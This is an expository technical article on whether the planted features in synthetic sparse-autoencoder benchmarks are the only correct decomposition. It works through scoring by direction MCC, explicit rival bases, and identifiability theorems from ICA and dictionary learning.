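# When planted features are not the only right answer: non-unique ground truth in interpretability testbeds

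## What is a planted feature basis, and how can it have rivals?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's outputs from the numbers inside it. A language model turns each word or word fragment it reads into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and changes that vector layer by layer. Much of the field assumes that each vector is a sum of simpler parts called features. For example, the vector for "Canada" might be a sum of features for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *Sparse but Wrong*). Each feature has a direction in the space of vectors. On any one input it also has an activation, a number that measures how strongly the feature is present and is zero when it is absent.

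A planted basis is a list of feature directions that researchers choose themselves. The term "basis" is used loosely here, because a basis in linear algebra has exactly as many members as the space has dimensions, and planted lists usually have many more. The researchers write a program, called the generator, that adds these directions together in varying amounts to produce artificial vectors. They then run an interpretability method on the vectors and check how much of the list it recovers. In doing so, they assume that the list is the only correct way to decompose the vectors, but sometimes there are others.

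### Why plant features at all

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model, partly because nobody has settled what counts as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They use the last and admit that it is slightly circular. They also remark that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat+car" seems to be a mixture of features. Most readers will share this intuition, but it doesn't provide a test. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) tries to turn it into a rough definition by requiring true features to be atomic, so that an arbitrary combination of two features need not count as a third.

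Even if researchers agreed on a definition, they would have no known correct answers to check their results against. They rely instead on indirect measures, such as how well a method rebuilds the vectors, or whether a verbal description of a component predicts when it is active. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give a reason to distrust these measures. They held parts of the standard tool, the sparse autoencoder, at or near random values and trained the rest. These partly trained versions scored 0.87 on a test of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Results also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. Only about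 30% of what the networks learned was common to different runs, so the lists of features from two such runs cannot both be complete and correct.

With synthetic data, the experimenter knows every feature direction and activation. According to its documentation, *SynthSAEBench*, a public benchmark of this kind from Decode Research, complements tests on real models because a method that cannot recover sparse features under controlled conditions is unlikely to recover them in real models. Success on synthetic data is less informative than failure. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that it establishes recovery only for the chosen generator, and a trained network may follow different rules.

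### The standard generator

Nearly all these testbeds use the same recipe. Each artificial vector $x$ is a weighted sum of $N$ planted directions $f_1, \dots, f_N$, usually of length one, in a space of $D$ dimensions:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i f_i$$

The weights $c_i$ are the activations. For each new vector, the generator first selects which features fire, then draws a strength for each of them. The rest get $c_i = 0$. Korznikov and colleagues plant 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and, in their simplest setting, let each fire independently with probability 0.00625, so 20 features are active per vector on average. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is more realistic. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, some fire far more often than others, their firings are correlated, and many belong to hierarchies in which, for example, "golden retriever" can fire only if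 "dog" does. About 34 features are active at a time.

Both generators have many more features than dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $D$. Because these directions overlap, reading off one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference stays small when few features are active at once, but when many are active it can make them impossible to recover. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, a simple readout that discards negative values recovers it exactly. But if all three are equally active, they sum to zero, and no method can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

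### Sparse autoencoders and their loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tries to run the generator backwards. It has a list of learned directions $w_1, \dots, w_L$, its dictionary. Each unit of the trained network, with its direction and its activation, is a latent; the word "feature" stays reserved for components of the data. An encoder computes the latents' activations $z_j$ from the input, and a decoder adds the directions back up:

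$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} z_j w_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned constants, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets many of the activations to zero. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make a loss small. In the classic version the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |z_j|$$

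averaged over the data. The first term is the error in rebuilding the input. The sum in the second is the L1 of the activations, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. The learned directions must have a fixed length, since otherwise the network could lower its L1 for free by shrinking the activations and stretching the directions. A more literal measure of sparsity is L0, the number of latents active on an input. Some newer designs drop the penalty and fix L0 outright. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and zeroes the rest, while BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, so that some can use more latents than others.

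This loss has a term for accuracy and a term for sparsity, but neither includes the planted directions. Researchers hope that the basis that does best on both will be the planted one.

### Scoring against the planted basis

To see whether the hope came true, researchers compare the two lists of directions. The usual score, in the form that Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give it, is

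$$\text{direction MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{|\langle f_i, w_j \rangle|}{\lVert f_i \rVert \, \lVert w_j \rVert}, \qquad n = \min(N, L)$$

The fraction is the absolute cosine of the angle between a planted and a learned direction. It is 1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. $M$ ranges over all ways of pairing planted directions with learned ones, each used at most once, and the score is the average absolute cosine under the best pairing. MCC stands for "mean correlation coefficient", a term from the literature on independent component analysis. It usually refers to a correlation between activations there, so the name here includes "direction".

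The score does not depend on the order of the latents or on the length or sign of their directions. Nor should it, because none of these affects the decomposition (doubling a direction and halving its activation gives the same product). The score falls below 1 if any matched direction tilts away from that of its planted feature. The two lists can differ in length without lowering the score, because the average covers only $n$ pairs. An SAE with 4,096 latents that perfectly matched 4,096 of 16,384 planted features would score 1, even though three quarters of the features were missing. In Decode Research's published results for SAEs of that size on that many features, with 25 latents active per input, the score ranges from 0.60 for the classic L1 design to 0.79 for the best design.

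### Two features that always fire together

Suppose that a generator includes two perpendicular directions of length one, $a$ and $b$, which always fire together and with equal strength $s$. Their joint contribution to any vector is

$$s\,a + s\,b = s\,(a+b)$$

However many samples the generator produces, this contribution stays on a single line, the one through $a+b$. Nothing in the data marks out $a$ and $b$ as the two ingredients. A single merged latent with direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and activation $\sqrt{2}\,s$ rebuilds the contribution perfectly. So does any pair of directions $u$ and $v$ with $u + v = a + b$, and there are infinitely many. Take a third direction $c$ of length one, perpendicular to both $a$ and $b$, and set

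$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,c, \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,c$$

These two also have length one, are perpendicular to each other, and add up to $a+b$. They are as valid a pair as the planted one, and they include a direction $c$ that the generator never used for this purpose.

The merged direction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with both $a$ and $b$, so the merged latent scores 0.71 when matched with either. The tilted pair scores lower, because $u$ and $v$ each have a cosine of exactly one half with both $a$ and $b$.

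| Dictionary | L0 | L1 | Direction MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pair $a$, $b$ | 2 | $2s$ | 1 |
| Merged latent | 1 | $1.41s$ | 0.71 |
| Tilted pair $u$, $v$ | 2 | $2s$ | 0.50 |

All three rebuild the data without error. The tilted pair is as sparse as the planted pair, and the merged latent is sparser than both. The merged latent also has a lower L1 than every possible rival, because activations on directions of length one must add up to at least the length of the vector they build, which here is $\sqrt{2}\,s$. An SAE that minimises its loss perfectly will therefore return the merged latent and score 0.71. The score falls as more features are bundled, to $1/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ perpendicular features that always fire together.

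The post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) reports a case close to this. Its data has two groups of two features, like two colours and two shapes, and every input has one feature from each group. In one version, the two features present always had equal strength, so there were only four kinds of input. Of five SAEs trained on a small network's encoding of these inputs, only one found any planted feature. Everything else they learned was a combination, such as "green circle" rather than "green" or "circle". The post treats this as a flaw in SAEs, but concedes that for such data the combinations are probably "a more natural basis" than the planted features.

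The example depends on the strengths being equal. Elhage and colleagues looked at pairs of features that always switch on together but whose strengths vary independently. When a small network had room for only one direction per pair, it stored $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and dropped the difference, $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. A latent that replaced $a$ and $b$ in this way would also score 0.71, but it would lose real information about the inputs.

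### Three readings of a low score

The same number, then, can go with quite different states of affairs, and it matters which one a testbed is in.

It may be that another dictionary is exactly equivalent to the planted one: it rebuilds every vector perfectly and does at least as well on sparsity and on any other criterion the experimenter has laid down. The always-together pair is the model case. More data will not help, and neither will a better SAE. The score measures the distance between two right answers, and only a change to the generator, the criteria or the scoring can improve matters. (Theorems on dictionary learning give conditions under which such rivals cannot exist.)

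The training objective may also favour a different basis even when the data single out the planted one. *Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, demonstrates this with 50 perpendicular features whose firings are correlated, 11 of them active on average. An SAE with L0 set to 11 learns the planted directions exactly. With L0 set to 5, it learns mixtures of correlated features, which give a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built by hand from the planted directions and held to the same limit. The mixtures are still not equivalent to the planted basis, because they leave error that the planted basis would remove if it had enough active latents. The starting point of training does not explain the result. In a smaller experiment with five features, the SAE started at the planted solution, and training still moved it away when L0 was set to 1.8 instead of the true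 value of 2. An L1 penalty can have a similar effect. Till argues that an SAE with too few latents may use one for a common combination of two features and leave out a rare third feature, if the reduction in the L1 penalty outweighs the occasional error.

The remaining possibility is that the planted basis is the unique best answer according to both the training objective and the data, but the method failed to find it. *Sparse but Wrong* gives a clear example with the same 50 features. In its experiment, SAEs started at the wrong L0 and moved gradually to the correct value of 11, where they stayed for the last 5,000 steps. An SAE that started too high, at 20, ended up with the planted features, while one that started too low, at 2, still had many wrong ones at the end. Both finished under the same objective on the same data, so the difference lies in the search. This last situation is the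 only one in which a low score means that the method did its job badly, which is how people usually interpret it.

The score alone can't distinguish the three cases. The most useful extra step, which produced the figures 2.73 and 4.88, is to put the planted directions into an SAE by hand and compute their loss. If the trained dictionary has a lower or equal loss and also reconstructs the data exactly and at least as sparsely, it is an equivalent answer. If it has a lower loss but leaves reconstruction error that the planted basis could remove, the objective is at fault. If the planted directions have the lower loss, the search failed.

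Without that step, the verdict can stay open even when the gap is very large. On the simplest data of Korznikov and colleagues, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 planted features, while a BatchTopK SAE of the same size and average L0 recovered three. Song and colleagues found a smaller gap on 16 features in 8 dimensions, with a direction MCC of 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for a standard SAE. TopK's success makes it very unlikely that the data of Korznikov and colleagues have an equivalent rival, and the BatchTopK SAE left about a third of the variance unexplained, so it had not found one. But it remains unclear whether BatchTopK's looser limit gives some other dictionary a lower training loss or whether training failed to reach the planted one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to a hard constraint that leaves less room for alternative representations, which would fit either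 explanation.

In *Sparse but Wrong* the planted directions are perpendicular, so the hand-built SAE can read each feature's activation directly from that feature's direction. Under superposition the directions overlap and the same readout picks up interference, so the comparison will make the planted basis look worse than it is unless it has an encoder trained for it.

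## When does theory guarantee that the planted basis is the only one?

When two planted features always fire together with equal strength, infinitely many other decompositions fit the data equally well. For some generators, theorems rule out such alternatives. They show that if the data arose in a certain way, every decomposition that meets certain requirements is the planted one, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. Features that the data and assumptions determine in this way are called identifiable. Most of these results come from two older fields. Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on the activations being statistically independent, while sparse dictionary learning relies on few of them being nonzero at once.

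### Independent sources

Linear independent component analysis (ICA) assumes the same weighted sum as the standard generator, but with linearly independent directions, so there are no more features than dimensions. Pierre Comon proved in *Independent component analysis, a new concept?* (1994) that if the activations are statistically independent and at most one is Gaussian, the data determine both the directions and the activations up to order and scale.

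Two sources are enough to see why. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be independent, with mean zero and variance one. Any rival pair must at least be uncorrelated, and if it also has variance one, it can differ from the original pair only by a reflection or a rotation through some angle $\theta$:

$$u_1 = \cos\theta\, c_1 + \sin\theta\, c_2, \qquad u_2 = -\sin\theta\, c_1 + \cos\theta\, c_2$$

If both sources are Gaussian, their joint density is proportional to $\exp(-(c_1^2 + c_2^2)/2)$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. This means $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent at every angle, so the planted axes cannot be identified from any amount of data.

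If both sources are instead uniform between $-\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}$, the cloud fills a square. When the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, $u_1$ reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{6}$ only at a corner of the square, where $u_2$ must be zero. A large $u_1$ therefore carries information about $u_2$, so the two are dependent. The same is true at every angle except multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap the sources or flip their signs. An algorithm can find the planted axes using the excess kurtosis of $u_1$, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. At rotation angle $\theta$, the excess kurtosis is $-1.2\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$, which is $-1.2$ on the planted axes and $-0.6$ halfway between them. For Gaussian sources, it is zero at every angle.

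One Gaussian source does not prevent identification, because the rotation ambiguity arises only between two or more Gaussian sources. If there are several, the non-Gaussian sources can still be identified individually, but the Gaussian ones can be recovered only as a group.

Sparse activations are not Gaussian, since a feature that is zero on 99% of inputs is far from normally distributed. Superposition is a bigger problem. With more sources than dimensions, each vector has fewer numbers than there are unknowns, so no linear readout can recover the sources. Jan Eriksson and Visa Koivunen showed in 2004 that the directions are still identifiable up to order and scale if the sources are independent, none of them is Gaussian, and no two directions are parallel. Independence can therefore determine the planted directions without determining the activations on each input. But many testbeds, including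 *SynthSAEBench*, deliberately drop independence.

### Four equivalence classes

"Up to order and scale" is one of several standards a theorem can meet. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition. Let $g$ be the map from true activations $z$ to data, and $f$ the learned map from data back to activations. Applying $g$ and then $f$ gives $h = f \circ g$. The method identifies the activations up to a class of changes if $h$ belongs to that class. The paper lists three classes, and the ICA literature also uses a fourth, the block class.

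| Class | Allowed change $h(z)$ | What the answer preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scale | $PDz$, with $P$ a reordering and $D$ a rescaling | each feature's activation, up to a constant factor |
| Elementwise nonlinear | $(h_1(z_{\pi(1)}), \dots, h_N(z_{\pi(N)}))$, each $h_i$ smooth and invertible, $\pi$ a reordering | each feature's activation, on a distorted scale |
| Block | an invertible map within each group of features, plus a reordering of groups | each group, but not its members |
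| Affine | $Az + b$, with $A$ invertible | all the information, with features mixed |

Comon's theorem guarantees that the sources can be identified up to permutation and scale. If two of the sources are Gaussian, those two can be identified only as a block, while the rest can still be identified up to permutation and scale. All four definitions assume that there are as many learned activations as true ones, which is seldom the case for an SAE.

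### Sparsity in place of independence

Dictionary learning makes no assumption about independence. Let the columns of $A$ be the $N$ planted directions in $D$ dimensions, and suppose that no input has more than $K$ active features. Call such activation vectors $K$-sparse. If someone handed us $A$, could we read off the activations? We could if

$$Ac = Ac' \;\Rightarrow\; c = c' \quad \text{for all } K\text{-sparse } c, c'$$

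The difference $c - c'$ has at most $2K$ nonzero entries, so the condition holds exactly when every set of $2K$ directions is linearly independent. Equivalently, the dictionary's spark, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set, must exceed $2K$.

The earlier example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, has spark 3, because any two are independent but all three are dependent. With one active feature per input, $2K = 2$, so the condition holds, and the data lie on three rays along the planted directions. With two active features, $2K = 4$, so the condition fails. The data now fill the plane, and we can rotate all three directions together by any angle. Every vector still lies between two of the new directions and is a sum of those two with non-negative activations, so the rotated directions fit the data exactly with the same L0.

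This problem rarely arises with random directions. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals*, note that almost every dictionary meets the spark condition once $D$ is at least $2K$. Korznikov and colleagues use 100 dimensions, which allows up to 50 active features per input, and fewer than one input in a hundred million from their simplest generator has more.

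Spark is all or nothing, so a dictionary can pass even if some of its directions are almost dependent. The restricted isometry property adds a margin:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert v \rVert^2 \le \lVert Av \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert v \rVert^2 \quad \text{for all } 2K\text{-sparse } v$$

with $\delta$ below 1. The left half prevents two different sparse activation vectors from producing nearly the same data. Random directions have this property with high probability once $D$ exceeds a constant times $K \log(N/K)$.

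All this assumes a known dictionary, but an SAE has to find the dictionary too. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved that the same spark condition still guarantees uniqueness if the samples are varied enough. Any dictionary with $N$ directions that fits the data exactly, with at most $K$ active on each input, is then the planted one up to order and scale. This holds without assuming that the other dictionary satisfies the spark condition.

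The case of three perpendicular features $a$, $b$ and $c$ illustrates the proof. Two of them fire on each input with varying strengths, so the data fill parts of three planes. Another basis of three latents that uses two per input must have a pair that spans each plane, because any other pair covers at most a line in that plane, and a finite number of lines cannot fill it. The planes of $a,b$ and $a,c$ meet in the line through $a$, so the latent that their two pairs share must lie on that line. The general proof works the same way, with $K$-dimensional subspaces instead of planes.

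"Sufficiently varied" is a demanding condition here. The sharpest random version of Hillar and Sommer's result assumes $K+1$ samples from every possible combination of $K$ features. With 16,384 features and 34 active at a time, there are more than $10^{104}$ combinations.

Garfinkle and Hillar showed that far fewer combinations are enough if each feature is the only one common to all the combinations it appears in, and every feature appears in equally many. For example, nine features could be arranged in a three-by-three grid where only whole rows and whole columns fire. Each feature is then the only one shared by its row and its column, so six combinations replace the 84 possible triples, and 1,014 suitably chosen samples guarantee uniqueness. The theorem also covers noisy samples, with an error in the recovered directions that grows in proportion to the noise. The guarantee is weaker if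 the dictionary is too large. In the grid example, each latent beyond nine reduces by one the number of features certain to appear in the dictionary. Garfinkle and Hillar stress that these conditions are sufficient but have not been shown to be necessary.

### Rivals of a different size

Both of these theorems fix the number of active latents or cap it at $K$. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) allows a wider range of rivals. The planted dictionary $A$ has $N$ unit-length directions and non-negative activations $z(x)$, with at most $K$ active on any input $x$. It also satisfies the lower bound of restricted isometry, $\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every $2K$-sparse $v$ and some fixed $\gamma > 0$. A rival has $L$ directions and at most $k$ active latents per input, and must meet the same conditions with $2k$ in place of $2K$.

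Theorem 1 then runs as follows. Suppose the planted activations are $K$-rich and the rival reproduces every input exactly.

- If $L = N$ and $k = K$, the rival is the planted dictionary, up to order.
- The rival cannot have $k < K$, however many directions it has.
- If $L < N$, then $k \ge 2K$: on some input, the smaller dictionary may need to activate twice as many latents as the planted one ever does, and no smaller limit will suffice.

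Only the order remains free because fixed lengths and non-negative activations remove the freedom of scale and sign.

The weight of the theorem rests on richness. For a set $S$ of $K$ features, let $E_S$ be the space of all activation vectors that are zero outside $S$, and let $Z_S$ be the vectors in $E_S$ that the generator actually produces. The activations are $K$-rich if, for every such $S$,

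$$Z_S \not\subseteq V_1 \cup \dots \cup V_r \quad \text{for any finite list of proper subspaces } V_1, \dots, V_r \text{ of } E_S$$

Richness requires that every set of $K$ features occur together with no others active, and that their strengths vary enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the strength vectors. When $K = 2$, these subspaces are lines through the origin, so the ratio between the two strengths must take infinitely many values. A finite dataset cannot be rich for $K > 1$, because drawing a line from the origin through each sample covers it with finitely many lines, so richness is a property of the generator.

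The proof of the first case uses intersecting subspaces, as above. The second case holds because fewer than $K$ latents cannot cover the $K$-dimensional space that $K$ independent directions span. For the third case, suppose $k < 2K$. Each planted direction is a sum of at most $k$ rival directions, which we call its partners. Any group of up to $2K$ planted directions has at least as many partners as members, because it spans that many dimensions. Any group of up to $K$ has at most $k$ partners, because a single set of $k$ rival directions must cover everything the group spans. Peng and colleagues prove from these facts about small groups that groups of every size have at least as many partners as members. By Hall's marriage theorem, a classical result on matching, we can then assign each planted direction a different partner, so the rival has at least $N$ directions. Peng and colleagues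 also provide a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step.

The factor of two cannot be improved when $K = 1$. If the planted features are two perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$ and a third, $d = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and each fires only by itself, then the shorter list $a, b$ also fits the data exactly, but uses two latents whenever $d$ fires. The theorem allows both lists. Whether $d$ counts as a feature or a mixture, like "cat+car", depends on whether one prefers fewer active latents or fewer directions in total.

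For SAEs the gaps in coverage matter. The theorem is silent about rivals with more than $N$ directions and $k \ge K$, and an SAE often has more latents than there are planted features. The isometry requirement also does some of the work. A dictionary that contains $a$, $b$ and the merged direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ has three dependent members and so fails the requirement whenever $k$ is at least 2. The theorem excludes such a dictionary by assumption, but nothing prevents an SAE from learning it. (Their other theorems concern dictionaries that are too small and fit only approximately.)

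### Putting common generators to the test

A generator meets the theory's conditions if features fire independently, their strengths vary continuously, and one ignores the rare inputs with too many active features. Every combination of features then has some chance of occurring. Other popular generators do not meet the theory's conditions.

**Constant strengths.** Suppose every active feature has a strength of exactly 1. For each set of $K$ features the generator produces only a finite number of activation patterns, and richness fails for any $K$ above 1. Sometimes a rival really does exist. Plant four perpendicular features $a, b, c, d$ of length one, let each pair fire equally often, and define

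$$a' = \tfrac12(-a+b+c+d), \quad b' = \tfrac12(a-b+c+d), \quad c' = \tfrac12(a+b-c+d), \quad d' = \tfrac12(a+b+c-d)$$

These four also have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Since $a' + b' = c + d$, $a' + c' = b + d$, and the same pattern holds for all six pairs, every input is the sum of two new features, each with strength 1. L0, L1 and the firing frequencies are unchanged. But each new direction has an absolute cosine of one half with each old one, so an SAE that learned this dictionary would get a direction MCC of 0.50.

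Small changes to the generator rule out this alternative. If $a$ and $b$ fire with unequal strengths, or if $a$ sometimes fires alone, reconstructing the input takes all four new features, one of them with a negative activation.

Constant strengths do not always permit a rival. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a uniqueness theorem that does not need strengths to vary. It assumes that each input has a bounded number of active features, that activations are not too small on average when they occur, and that directions are nearly perpendicular. It also requires that, for any two features, the share of one's inputs on which the other also fires be far below $1/\sqrt{N}$. As $N$ grows, all decompositions that meet these conditions agree with one minimal list, up to order, scale and the splitting of a feature into several, with an error that tends to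 zero. A large generator with constant strengths can meet these conditions without meeting richness. Failing a theorem's sufficient condition shows only that the theorem offers no guarantee. Showing that a rival exists requires constructing one, as with the four features above.

**Features that never fire alone.** These pass or fail according to the company they keep. In the example with three planes no feature ever fires alone, but each has changing partners, and that is enough. A feature with a fixed companion is different. If "golden retriever" fires only when "dog" does, then any set $S$ that includes the first but not the second will violate richness. Here a rival exists as well. Peng and colleagues give the identity, for a parent feature with direction $a_i$ and activation $z_i$, a child with $a_j$ and $z_j$, and any $\lambda \ge 0$:

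$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

Both features still fire on the same inputs, and all activations stay non-negative. The parent's direction is unchanged, but the child's has moved. If the two were perpendicular and $\lambda = 1$, the child's new direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the planted one. The two versions have the same L0. After the directions are rescaled to length one, the new version has a higher L1, so an L1 criterion would rule it out. But if the parent is always active enough, negative values of $\lambda$ are also possible, and they give a lower L1 than the planted version.

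When two features $a$ and $b$ always fire together, richness fails for any set that contains one but not the other. If their strengths are equal, a single merged latent can replace both. If their strengths vary independently, the data fill the wedge between $a$ and $b$, and any two directions in the same plane whose wedge contains $a$ and $b$ can reconstruct all the data with two non-negative activations. Peng and colleagues remark that exactly co-occurring features are impossible to disentangle. This is right if sparsity means L0, but too strong in general. Among all pairs of unit directions that fit the data with non-negative activations, $a$ and $b$ have the lowest L1, because a wider pair must combine both its directions to produce at least one of them, and by the triangle inequality this takes more total activation. Whether another pair fits equally well therefore depends on the experimenter's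 criteria.

### From a unique answer to a trained SAE

Uniqueness theorems apply to dictionaries that fit the data exactly, but they don't guarantee that training will find one. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) drew 100,000 samples from a generator with 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, five of them active at a time with varying strengths. Such directions almost certainly satisfy the spark condition, but an ordinary TopK SAE with five active latents reached a mean matched cosine of only 0.479 with the planted directions. A variant trained to rank its latents in a fixed order reached 0.814, with less than a third of the reconstruction error. So a much better solution existed, and ordinary training had probably missed it.

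Wang and colleagues support their variant with a theorem that the spark condition guarantees exact recovery, but the theorem sets no condition on how varied the samples are. The four features that fire in pairs at strength 1 meet its assumptions, yet the planted basis is not the only right answer for them, so the theorem cannot hold as stated.

A few results address SAEs directly. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study a simplified SAE with no biases or L1 penalty, whose encoder and decoder share weights, and conclude that it generally fails to recover the true features. Their examples, however, concern activations, not directions. In one, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in exactly opposite directions. The generator adds the features together before the SAE receives them, so these two nearly cancel and their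 separate strengths are lost. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, but its dictionary still contains all three planted directions, so its direction MCC would be 1.

As the probability that any given feature is inactive approaches 1, almost every non-empty input has a single active feature, so features do not interfere with one another. Cui and colleagues prove that in this limit the planted directions minimise the loss and return the correct activations. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, this solution is also unique up to order. The result requires every two planted directions to be at least 90 degrees apart. A space of $D$ dimensions has room for at most $2D$ such directions, so the result does not cover the generator of Korznikov and colleagues, which plants 3,200 directions where the limit is 200. The proof also does not show whether training reaches the minimum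 of the loss.

Chen and colleagues analyse training itself. Their algorithm gives each latent a negative bias so that it fires on only a small, preset fraction of inputs. If training starts with enough random latents, each planted feature has at least one that already points partly towards it. That latent fires mostly when the feature is strong, and each update pulls it closer to the feature. They prove that, with high probability, every planted feature ends up with a latent whose cosine with it approaches 1 after a fixed number of steps.

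Chen and colleagues' proof assumes random Gaussian directions and the conditions of their uniqueness theorem. It also assumes that features are similarly common and strong enough when they occur, that the bias lies in a certain range, and that latents don't influence one another during training. Because of this last simplification, the proof requires about a million times as many latents as features when three equally strong features are active at a time and each latent fires on 1% of inputs. Their simulations testing this requirement, in which latents did interact, used at most three times as many.

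The limit on co-occurrence seems to matter in practice as well as in the proof. In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%. "Golden retriever" co-occurs with "dog" 100% of the time, so the theorem does not cover generators with such hierarchies.

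## What can be recovered when features are mixed nonlinearly?

Dictionary learning and linear ICA both assume that the generator adds its features together. Some testbeds put a neural network in between. The experimenter feeds the planted features to a small network, trains it on a task, and runs an SAE on one of its hidden layers. The experimenter still knows every planted activation, but training now determines how the hidden layer encodes them, and the encoding may be curved. A feature then has an activation but perhaps no single direction. The literature on this problem speaks of factors instead, and writes

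$$x = g(z)$$

where $z$ lists the factors, $x$ is the vector the method receives, and the mixing function $g$ is smooth and invertible but unknown. Without planted directions to compare, researchers usually report activation MCC, the mean correlation between learned and true activations after the best one-to-one matching.

### Independent components that are not the planted ones

Statistical independence is enough to identify the factors if $g$ is linear and at most one factor is Gaussian, but not for a general $g$. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; full journal paper 1999) that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many ways to turn the data into independent components.

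Their construction, which Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001) set out in the textbook *Independent Component Analysis*, uses conditional distribution functions. For two observed coordinates it is

$$y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$$

$y_1$ is the percentile of $x_1$ among all inputs, written as a fraction, and $y_2$ is the percentile of $x_2$ among inputs with the same $x_1$. Percentiles within any group are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $y_2$ has the same distribution whatever $x_1$ is, which makes $y_1$ and $y_2$ independent. Similarly, $y_3$ is the percentile of $x_3$ among inputs with the same $x_1$ and $x_2$, and so on.

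Suppose the planted factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the data are $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $x_2 = z_2$. Where the sum is at most 1, the construction gives

$$y_1 = \tfrac12 (z_1+z_2)^2, \qquad y_2 = \frac{z_2}{z_1+z_2}$$

with mirror-image formulas where the sum exceeds 1. One component now encodes the total and the other encodes the second factor's share of it. They are independent and uniform, exactly like the planted pair, and anyone who has them can compute $z_1$ and $z_2$. But their activation MCC with the planted pair is only 0.68. The mixing here is linear, so linear ICA would have found the planted factors. The rival appears as soon as the method may use nonlinear readouts.

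There are infinitely many solutions, since multiplying the data by an invertible matrix before taking percentiles generally gives another one. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the construction also works on data whose true factors were never independent. Independent outputs are therefore not evidence that a method has found any of the planted features.

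The textbook gives a counting argument for why linear mixing is so different. Near any one point, a smooth $g$ can be approximated by a matrix, and independence constrains that matrix but leaves $n(n-1)/2$ free numbers for $n$ factors. If $g$ is linear, the matrix is the same everywhere, so a second point can supply the missing constraints, whereas if $g$ is nonlinear, each new point adds a new matrix with its own free numbers. With two factors, each point has one free number, which acts like an angle.

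### Rotating by an angle that depends on the radius

A second example makes that angle visible. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent standard Gaussians, let $r$ be the distance of $z$ from the origin, and rotate each point by an angle $\alpha(r)$:

$$u = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha(r) & -\sin\alpha(r) \\ \sin\alpha(r) & \cos\alpha(r) \end{pmatrix} z$$

The map rotates each circle around the origin by an angle that depends on its radius $r$. It preserves area and leaves $r$ unchanged, and the Gaussian density depends only on $r$, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again independent standard Gaussians. If $g$ maps $z$ to the data, then undoing the rotation and then applying $g$ maps $u$ to the same data.

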